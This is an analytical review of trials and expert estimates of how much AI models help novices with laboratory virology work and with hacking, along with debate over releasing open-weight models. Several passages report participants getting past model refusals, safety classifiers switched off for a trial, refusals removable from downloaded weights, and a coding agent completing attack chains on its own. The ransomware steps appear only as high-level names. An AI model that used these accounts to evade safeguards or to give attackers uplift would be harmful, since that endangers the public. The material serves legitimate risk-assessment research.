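A model that understood its users better might ask for the missing details. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) tested several ways to improve models' theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else knows and wants. In interactive tests, the best version of GPT-4o improved by only 0.25 points overall, from 83.18 to 83.43. Some versions of Llama-3.1-8B got worse, by up to 1.76 points. These are small, older models or modest adjustments to them, so a model built from the start to question its users might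 do better.

Developers could look for such improvements more cheaply by having a second model play the user. When Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o as the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Across the scenarios, the simulated patients' results on this question were unrelated to people's results. Chang and colleagues had more success after training a simulator on real conversations, which raised its correlation with actual users' accuracy by 22 to 26 points, but collecting those conversations requires recruiting people first.

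Practice seems to help somewhat. On most of the biology sets, novices with models improved the longer they worked on a task, while those without models barely changed. Some participants also had experience writing prompts or testing models. The trial didn't include a randomized comparison of experienced and inexperienced users, so it can't show how much of the gap practice would remove.

The best evidence for closing the gap comes from agents. *CentaurEval* (2025) paired people with coding agents on programming problems that Claude Sonnet 4 rarely solved alone (0.67% in one set-up and 2.89% in another). People working with agents did far better, and about half of them adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI had proposed. The problems suited collaboration, since people alone also did badly on the harder ones, so the result doesn't mean that a person will improve every agent's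 work.

When an agent carries out a whole task, the user also has fewer chances to leave out a detail or discard a good answer. The biggest gain in the biology trial was on a computer task, ABC-Bench's fragment design, where models raised the average score from 16.7% to 77.8%.

So the gap should shrink fastest in work done entirely on a computer, including much of hacking, and persist where people have to describe what they see, judge competing suggestions or work with their hands.

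### Paid volunteers, attackers and written answers

Someone planning an attack would differ from these participants in ways that could make uplift larger or smaller. Attackers may work for months, learn which model to trust and keep trying after a failure. Most participants who answered the written biology questions got no bonus for correct answers, which discouraged cheating but may also have made them less persistent. The average novice is less relevant to misuse than the most capable few, because one successful attacker could do great harm.

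However, attackers have to describe their problems to the model themselves, and the medical trial suggests that people leave out a lot of information when they do this.

Safeguards may not have slowed the novices down much. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This figure comes from written comments that an AI model sorted into categories, so it includes any participants who had difficulty but didn't mention it. The same method marked 22% of control participants as describing a model's refusal, although they had no model. The 89.6% is therefore a rough figure, and it comes from closed models. Refusals should be even less of an obstacle with an open-weight model, since users can remove them.

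All of these trials also measured only answers given on a screen. A novice who picks the right explanation for a failed experiment might not have the skill to repeat the experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested practical skill directly by having 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks.

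## Trials in which people do practical work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 novices had to produce physical samples that passed a test. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research non-profit Active Site, set five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three were the "core" tasks, which together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. For each task, participants got a goal and an equipped laboratory, but no instructions and no help from staff. The few earlier laboratory studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer or tested only short tasks.

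### How the laboratory trial worked

Participants first had four hours of training in how to use AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Both groups came in for 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject, but nobody had more than two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques.

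The group with models could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and, from 7 August, GPT-5. The developers' safety classifiers were off. Firewalls blocked the other group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Four members of that group admitted to occasionally using AI for the study, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

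The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the main AI developers set up, paid for part of the trial. A finding of little uplift suits its members. But Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them, so the result would have been hard to bias.

That outcome was completing all three core tasks, which five people with only the internet and four people with models did. The rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the intervals come from the paper.

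| Task | Internet only, % | With models, % | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78 | 82 | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55 | 69 | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18 | 16 | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12 | 18 | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 7 | 10 | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

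### Four completions against five

The standard error of the difference in the last row is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of −1.4 gives a rough 95% interval from about −9 to +6 points.

This formula is unreliable when so few people succeed. If only one person with models had finished, it would give an interval of −1.2% to 3.8% for that group's true completion rate, which can't be negative. The interval in the table comes from a method that works better for small counts, and it is slightly wider.

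Hong and colleagues had registered an approximate significance test but switched to Fisher's exact test before they knew which participants had used models. The exact test takes as given that nine people finished. If models made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to be in either group, and the chance that at least four were in the group with models is about 76%, which is the reported P value of 0.759. It isn't the probability that models don't help. For the result to be significant, at least eight of the nine would have had to be in the group with models.

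The trial found no significant difference, but its data are compatible with a large effect in either direction as well as with none. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut a novice's chance of finishing by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

How many people would it take to detect a doubling? For a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, which is what the trial aimed for, the usual formula for the number of people per group is

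n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The formula gives about 72 people per group for those rates, close to the 75 they planned for. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people per group, or 700 in all, and slightly more with an exact test. The researchers calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

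The trial rules out a large gain in percentage points. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would finish without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 points. The upper end of the trial's interval is only 6.9 points. However, the forecast was also a 2.25-fold increase, and so few people finished in either group that the interval for the ratio only just includes an increase of that size.

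### Help with parts of the work

People with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But that comparison excludes dropouts, and it is one of a dozen that the researchers made without correcting for the number of tests.

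Fourteen people with models produced the virus, compared with nine without, but only four of the 14 had also assembled the DNA correctly, compared with five of the nine. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials, so although people who used them requested materials sooner, they were no more likely to request the right ones.

Active Site explains the low overall rate by multiplying the chances of success on the three tasks. That would give about 1% in the internet group, but the actual rate was 6.6%, so success was evidently concentrated among a few capable people. These people matter most for misuse, and a trial of this size includes only a handful of them.

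Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, so that data on common outcomes could inform the estimates for rare ones. They estimate that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that range and an 85.5% chance that it is above 1.

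This is a sensible use of the data, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished. The 1.42 figure is also not an estimate for building a virus. Multiplying it across three tasks would suggest almost a threefold increase, but the same statistical model gives 1.32 for the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). That estimate is above 1 only because the model also uses the other results, since the raw ratio was 0.79.

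The researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with models succeeded than of the group without. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the fourth. In the analysis that accounts for this, the probability that models helped people get further is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

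### Do benchmarks overstate practical help, or was the trial too small?

One reading of the trial is that benchmarks greatly overstate how much models help novices. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their high scores on tests such as VCT, where o3 had scored about twice as high as expert virologists. If those scores meant that a model could help a novice almost as well as an expert could, more than four of 77 people should have finished.

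Participants' behavior and opinions fit this reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Heavy users of the models were not clearly better at growing cells than light users.

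The other reading is that the trial was too small, and its models too old, to be reassuring. It would probably have failed to detect a doubling. Two-fifths of the group with models never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, so more practised users might have got more out of the same models. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. However, they left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

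These readings are compatible. The trial is good evidence that models with high VCT scores in 2025 did not greatly increase the share of novices who could do the work. It is weak evidence about smaller gains and provides little evidence about models released since.

The trial also left out people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university biology may gain more than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial found no sign that models helped its more experienced participants more, but all the participants were close to beginners, so it was unlikely to detect such a difference.

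### Planning trials and the UK's unpublished laboratory work

Most earlier public trials on biological misuse, including studies by OpenAI and RAND, asked people to write plans or find information. Many found little improvement over the internet alone. The UK AI Security Institute reported a much larger effect in December 2025. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

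Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 10% of people with the internet wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 34% of people with a model did. If 50% did with the internet, 82% would with a model, which is about 1.6 times as many. The 4.7 ratio is close to the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found for written questions, which makes sense because a protocol is also a written answer. A novice who writes a good protocol may still be unable to follow it.

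The institute has also run laboratory studies. Transformer quotes its finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Active Site trial. Specialists had expected growing cells to be hard for novices, but 55% of Active Site's participants did it using only the internet. The quoted finding doesn't include a success rate for people without a model. The institute says it hopes to release more of its laboratory results, which could considerably change what the overall evidence shows.

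### Cyber trials

RAND ran a randomised trial of hacking for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people, from novices to participants with technical skills, attempted challenges that included three complete attack chains. Half could use AI models. RAND names five models, all closed: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

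The uplift in completing whole attacks was mostly not statistically significant. Hardly anyone finished the two harder chains, with or without AI, as was also the case with Active Site's core sequence. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. AI helped mainly at the start. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave novices enough skill or motivation to begin.

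Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without. This difference wasn't statistically significant either, and it is hard to interpret because it covers only people who finished. If AI also helped some slower novices finish, the real speedup was larger than 2.2 times.

RAND's result was out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas participants in the trial had up to eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

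This rerun is a model-only test, since no novice took part. But the agent did the whole job, so Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, although some novices would get stuck on the installation. The rerun used different models and replaced the chatbot with an agent, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that the challenges have no defenders. AI may strengthen defence as well.

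The NeuroGrid hacking contest involved more people but wasn't a randomised trial. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge on the training platform Hack The Box. About 73% of the AI teams solved one or more, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But teams chose whether to use AI, and people who can set up an agent for a hacking contest are unlikely to be typical entrants, so some of the 27-point gap probably reflects differences between the people on the teams. Hack The Box also has a business reason to promote such events.

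### Software developers who were slower with AI

The best-known mismatch between benchmark scores and practical work comes from a study of software development, not misuse. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the evaluation group METR recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on mature software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the strongest models on coding benchmarks.

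AI increased the time the developers took by 19%. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had forecast cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which is a good reason not to rely on participants' own estimates in place of a control group.

The slowdown is less certain than the failure of the forecasts. METR's 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 39.0% more time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the data with a method meant for small numbers of participants and gets −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes no effect. Neither interval is close to the forecast saving of 24%. The size of the slowdown also depends on the averaging method, and the same data support both "19% slower" and "24% more hours" because total hours give long tasks more weight.

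METR repeated the study in late 2025 and found the opposite effect. For developers who had also taken part the first time, *Counting the Bandages* gives time savings of 18% or 25%, depending on the method. Only nine developers returned, and METR warned about selection bias. The developers AI helps most have come to depend on it, and they may avoid a study that forbids it on some of their tasks. If so, the true saving was larger.

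The developers in these trials were specialists working on code they knew well, so they had little to learn from a model and many chances to lose time using it. A novice in a laboratory is in almost the opposite position. The trials are still relevant because they measured a loss despite a strong benchmark score, which experts in two fields had failed to predict, and because the result seems to have changed within a year.

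### Carrying results over to open-weight models

Active Site's trial used only closed models, RAND names only closed models, and the developers in METR's trial relied mainly on Claude. People have used open-weight models in other randomised trials, such as the medical study with Llama 3, but those trials tested answers to questions, not practical work. Any figure for how much GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would help a novice in a laboratory is therefore an extrapolation from other models.

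In the earlier formula, uplift = qma(1 − b), a benchmark helps estimate m, the model's accuracy. The usual argument that an open-weight model would give the same uplift as a closed one with the same benchmark scores therefore depends on q and a also being the same, meaning that people would ask both models equally good questions and apply their answers equally well. In practice, the open-weight model could give less uplift or more. It could give less because a company's app may make it easier to upload a photograph or search the web than the software a novice finds for a downloaded model. It could give more because even a less accurate model can sometimes convey a larger share of its knowledge to users, as Command R+ did in the medical trial. Participants in Active Site's trial could also compare answers from three companies' models, which someone relying on one open-weight model can't do.

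Refusals affect the two main trials differently. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, which is closer to running downloaded weights than to using an ordinary chatbot. In RAND's trial, half the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. An equally capable open-weight model with its refusals removed would presumably have helped them somewhat more, so RAND's figures may be too low for such models.

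The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 report put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones. On that estimate, models as good as those available when Active Site's trial began in June 2025 became downloadable between about October 2025 and February 2026, the month the results came out. By then the trial was out of date for closed models but nearly current for open-weight ones. It is now out of date for open-weight models too, because those of mid-2026, such as GLM-5.2, are very probably better at virology questions than the models the novices used, judging by VCT scores.

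Researchers could test the assumption by adding a group with an open-weight model to the next trial. If about 6% of people finish with either kind of model, showing that the open-weight group is no more than 5 percentage points worse would take around 390 people per group. Tasks that more novices can finish would make it easier to detect a difference between having a model and having none, but even the 13.6-point gain in growing cells would take about 215 people per group to detect reliably. A first check for hacking would take far less effort. RAND could give its existing challenges to GLM-5.3, and if the model solved them as easily as Claude Code did, the result would be directly relevant to what a novice could do with downloaded weights.

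## Expert estimates that turn scores into risk

Even a perfect trial of GLM-5.3 would show only how much better people did certain tasks with it. A government deciding whether to act also wants to know how many people would try to cause harm, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Nobody can measure these things by experiment, so researchers ask experts to estimate them, a method called expert elicitation.

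*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot for SaferAI. In its scenario, a criminal group breaks into a large company's network. The experts considered one step, creating and deploying malware, to which professional forecasters had given a 25% chance of success without AI. They went through five hacking puzzles from Cybench in order of difficulty, each time assuming that the puzzle was the hardest one a model could solve and estimating the group's chance of success with that model's help. They wrote down each estimate, compared it with other experts' estimates, discussed the differences and revised it, all within 15 minutes per puzzle. The researchers averaged the final estimates and didn't require the experts to agree.

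The estimates were 30–35% for the models then available and 40–65% for a model that could solve everything in Cybench. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood what was asked. The uplift of 5 to 10 points for existing models is therefore a small difference between two groups' guesses.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used conditional questions in a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to FRI's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the experts had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

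FRI asked experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and the median estimate was 0.3%. It then asked how that estimate would change if AI models had reached various capability levels by early 2026. The median rose fivefold, to 1.5%, in the scenario where a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on VCT, a troubleshooting test.

Most participants didn't expect a model to match that team until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio then gave the test to teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

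The experts gave the 1.5% annual risk estimate while imagining a model that reached this level years before they expected one to, so the current risk may be different. Some of the increase could reflect other surprising advances that might occur in such a world. Now that o3 has passed the test so soon, the experts might also decide that the test is less relevant to real attacks than they had thought.

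A later FRI survey gives this some support. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 77 people surveyed after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The panel was different and the definition was slightly broader, since it included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage, but the result doesn't suggest that the risk had risen fivefold. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

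In the 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell back to 0.4%. This more reassuring figure doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the safeguards included a requirement that frontier models keep their weights closed.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

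Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extend the pilot from one step to whole attacks. They build nine risk models, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each one multiplies four quantities:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the probability of success is also a product:

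P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

The experts estimate each probability assuming that the previous step has worked and that the attacker's AI can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. For some steps the benchmark is Cybench, and for others it is BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

The table gives the most likely chance of success, in per cent, for each of five steps of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The 5th to 95th percentiles are in brackets.

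| Step | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60 (25–90) | 66 (18–93) | 77 (25–92) |
| Running code | 50 (20–90) | 61 (10–92) | 60 (23–90) |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70 (25–90) | 76 (18–95) | 82 (26–95) |
| Moving between machines | 65 (50–80) | 70 (45–86) | 71 (46–89) |
| Disrupting the victim's systems | 80 (60–90) | 82 (69–93) | 84 (69–95) |

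Four other steps already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI, so the researchers didn't ask for new estimates of them. Those four probabilities multiply to 0.585, which makes the attacker's overall chance without AI

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.585 ≈ 6.4%

The same calculation gives about 10% with the best AI of late 2025 and 13% with an AI that solves every task. Murray and colleagues assume ten criminal groups, 200 attempts per group each year and about $0.8 million in damage per success. At a 6.4% success rate, that comes to $102 million in damage a year.

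Multiplying the most likely values ignores the uncertainty, which is much larger than the change from one column to the next. Murray and colleagues therefore draw a random value for every factor from an expert's range, multiply the draws and repeat this 100,000 times. With the best AI of late 2025, 90% of the simulated annual totals fall between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. The most common total is $103 million. Its closeness to the figure without AI doesn't show that AI adds nothing, because that figure comes from plain multiplication and the two methods can give very different answers. For example, the most common simulated value for the chance of a successful attack is 1.6%, compared with 10% from multiplication, at least partly because a low draw at any step pulls down the whole product.

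The estimates with AI in the table come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers had play five invented cybersecurity experts because asking real ones takes weeks or months. Nine human experts also estimated this scenario, which required 50 sets of estimates from each of them, but the other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts alone. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The humans' answers implied increases in total risk that could be more than ten times as large as those from the simulated experts.

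Oddly, the simulated experts' most likely value for the chance of running code falls slightly as the AI improves, and total risk falls in two of the nine scenarios when attackers get AI. Murray and colleagues attribute those falls partly to simulated experts who gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes four checks on the simulated experts: whether they could judge how hard a puzzle was, whether their uplift estimates rose with difficulty, whether they responded sensibly to stronger attackers or defences, and whether they agreed with people. The simulated experts agreed closely with one of two human groups. These checks can expose incoherent answers, but none compares the estimates with real attacks.

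The benchmarks are also a poor fit for some steps. The estimated chance that a victim pays the ransom depends on Cybench, because Cybench has cryptography puzzles and good encryption might make victims more likely to pay. Murray and colleagues concede that neither benchmark is ideal for this, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Their risk models assume attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, which fits a downloaded model better than a closed one. They also leave out improvements in defences, so they may overstate the damage.

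### Why expert agreement doesn't validate a benchmark

Expert elicitation makes disagreements more specific. Someone who thinks $102 million is too high can say whether they object to the ten groups, the 200 attempts or the 6.4%. Experts also estimate how many attackers there are and how much damage they cause, which no benchmark measures.

Expert estimates can't show that a benchmark score predicts uplift, because they already rely on the experts' belief that it does. In medicine, researchers validate a surrogate measure against an outcome they measure separately, but here the "outcome" is an opinion that experts form by looking at the score. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connect benchmark performance to uplift in their risk factors.

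Active Site's laboratory trial provided a check on experts' forecasts of one link between scores and risk, the effect of AI on novices' practical work. The panel as a whole had greatly overestimated novices' success, and the specialists were furthest off. The median virologist predicted that 30% of novices would finish the core tasks without models and 40% with them, while the generalist forecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The actual rates were 6.6% without models and 5.2% with them. Only 17 virologists took part, so the ranking of the groups could be due to chance, but knowing the work well evidently didn't guarantee a good forecast of how beginners would do.

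Parry and colleagues showed the panel the results and asked about outbreak risk again. Of the 65 people who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a reasonable response to one small trial, but it shows how much the estimates depend on beliefs that the trial didn't test.

Twenty years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence that the annual risk is 0.3% rather than 1.5%. The chance of going that long without one is 94% at the lower risk and 74% at the higher.

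A more promising approach starts from what people can do. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a hypothetical trial result instead of a benchmark score. Righetti supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

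His 90% ranges are wide, 0.02–1.4% before and 0.15–13% after, because he still has to estimate how many capable people would attempt an attack. A trial could test his starting assumption, though. Active Site's trial used different tasks from the one he describes, but it found no gain close to 10 points with mid-2025 models.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Developers have acted without waiting for reliable estimates. Several companies strengthened the biology safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices serious help, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Such decisions draw heavily on model-only tests. The biology assessment in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, for example, includes open-ended ProtocolQA and tests of virology troubleshooting and tacit knowledge.

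A developer following this rule doesn't need to know how large the uplift is, which is sensible for safeguards that impose little burden. FRI's median figures imply at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, because the risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people rises by 1.2 percentage points. If the experts overestimated the increase tenfold, the figure is still at least 120. A filter that occasionally inconveniences biologists could be worth having in either case. Withholding a model that thousands of laboratories would use is harder to justify at the lower figure, so the size of the uplift matters more as the precaution becomes more burdensome.

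Zhang argues that open-weight developers have particular reason to be cautious before release because they can't take back published weights. Murray and colleagues add that uplift trials are costly and sometimes infeasible. Nobody can realistically recruit a state's best hackers for a trial, and a trial can't measure the effect of a model that doesn't exist yet.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further, claiming that existing models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They base this on examples, which can show that a model gives useful guidance but not how many people could follow it. Active Site's trial gives reason to doubt that many novices could. It is much weaker evidence about the few unusually capable and determined people whom Brent and McKelvey have in mind.

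Critics argue that the evidence is too weak to justify restrictions. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research then available and found that studies were often speculative or limited in their methods and transparency. Trials have since improved the evidence, but each side can cite a trial that supports it, because novices gained much more on written questions than in the laboratory.

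Saturation is a more serious problem for the rule. Once leading models all match the best team of virologists, FRI's condition no longer distinguishes between them. SaferAI's scale similarly stops at the hardest benchmark task. Zhang reports that Anthropic has met the same difficulty. In February 2026 it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and it warned that ruling out its next threshold might soon be impossible. If no capable model can pass, a policy of restricting models whose risk can't be ruled out will restrict every capable model, whatever it scores.

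Brent and McKelvey propose building better benchmarks around the tasks a weapons project requires. That would restore some ability to tell models apart for a while, but experts would have to estimate again, for each new test, how scores relate to harm.

Restrictions also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, closed models' guardrails got in the way. Zhang replies that attackers need only one successful exploit while defenders must guard against all of them, and he cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that offence has the advantage, at least in the short term. Even if he's right, a restriction that defenders obey and attackers can evade would increase that advantage.

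Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose company competes with Z.ai, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills approach the state of the art.

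Two weeks is long enough for partners to run benchmarks and for defenders to fix some flaws, but much too short for a trial like Active Site's. Registration and filters don't restrict downloaded copies, so a developer that can't rule out serious harm must choose whether to publish the weights, delay them or keep them closed. Keeping them closed achieves the most when the marginal risk is high.
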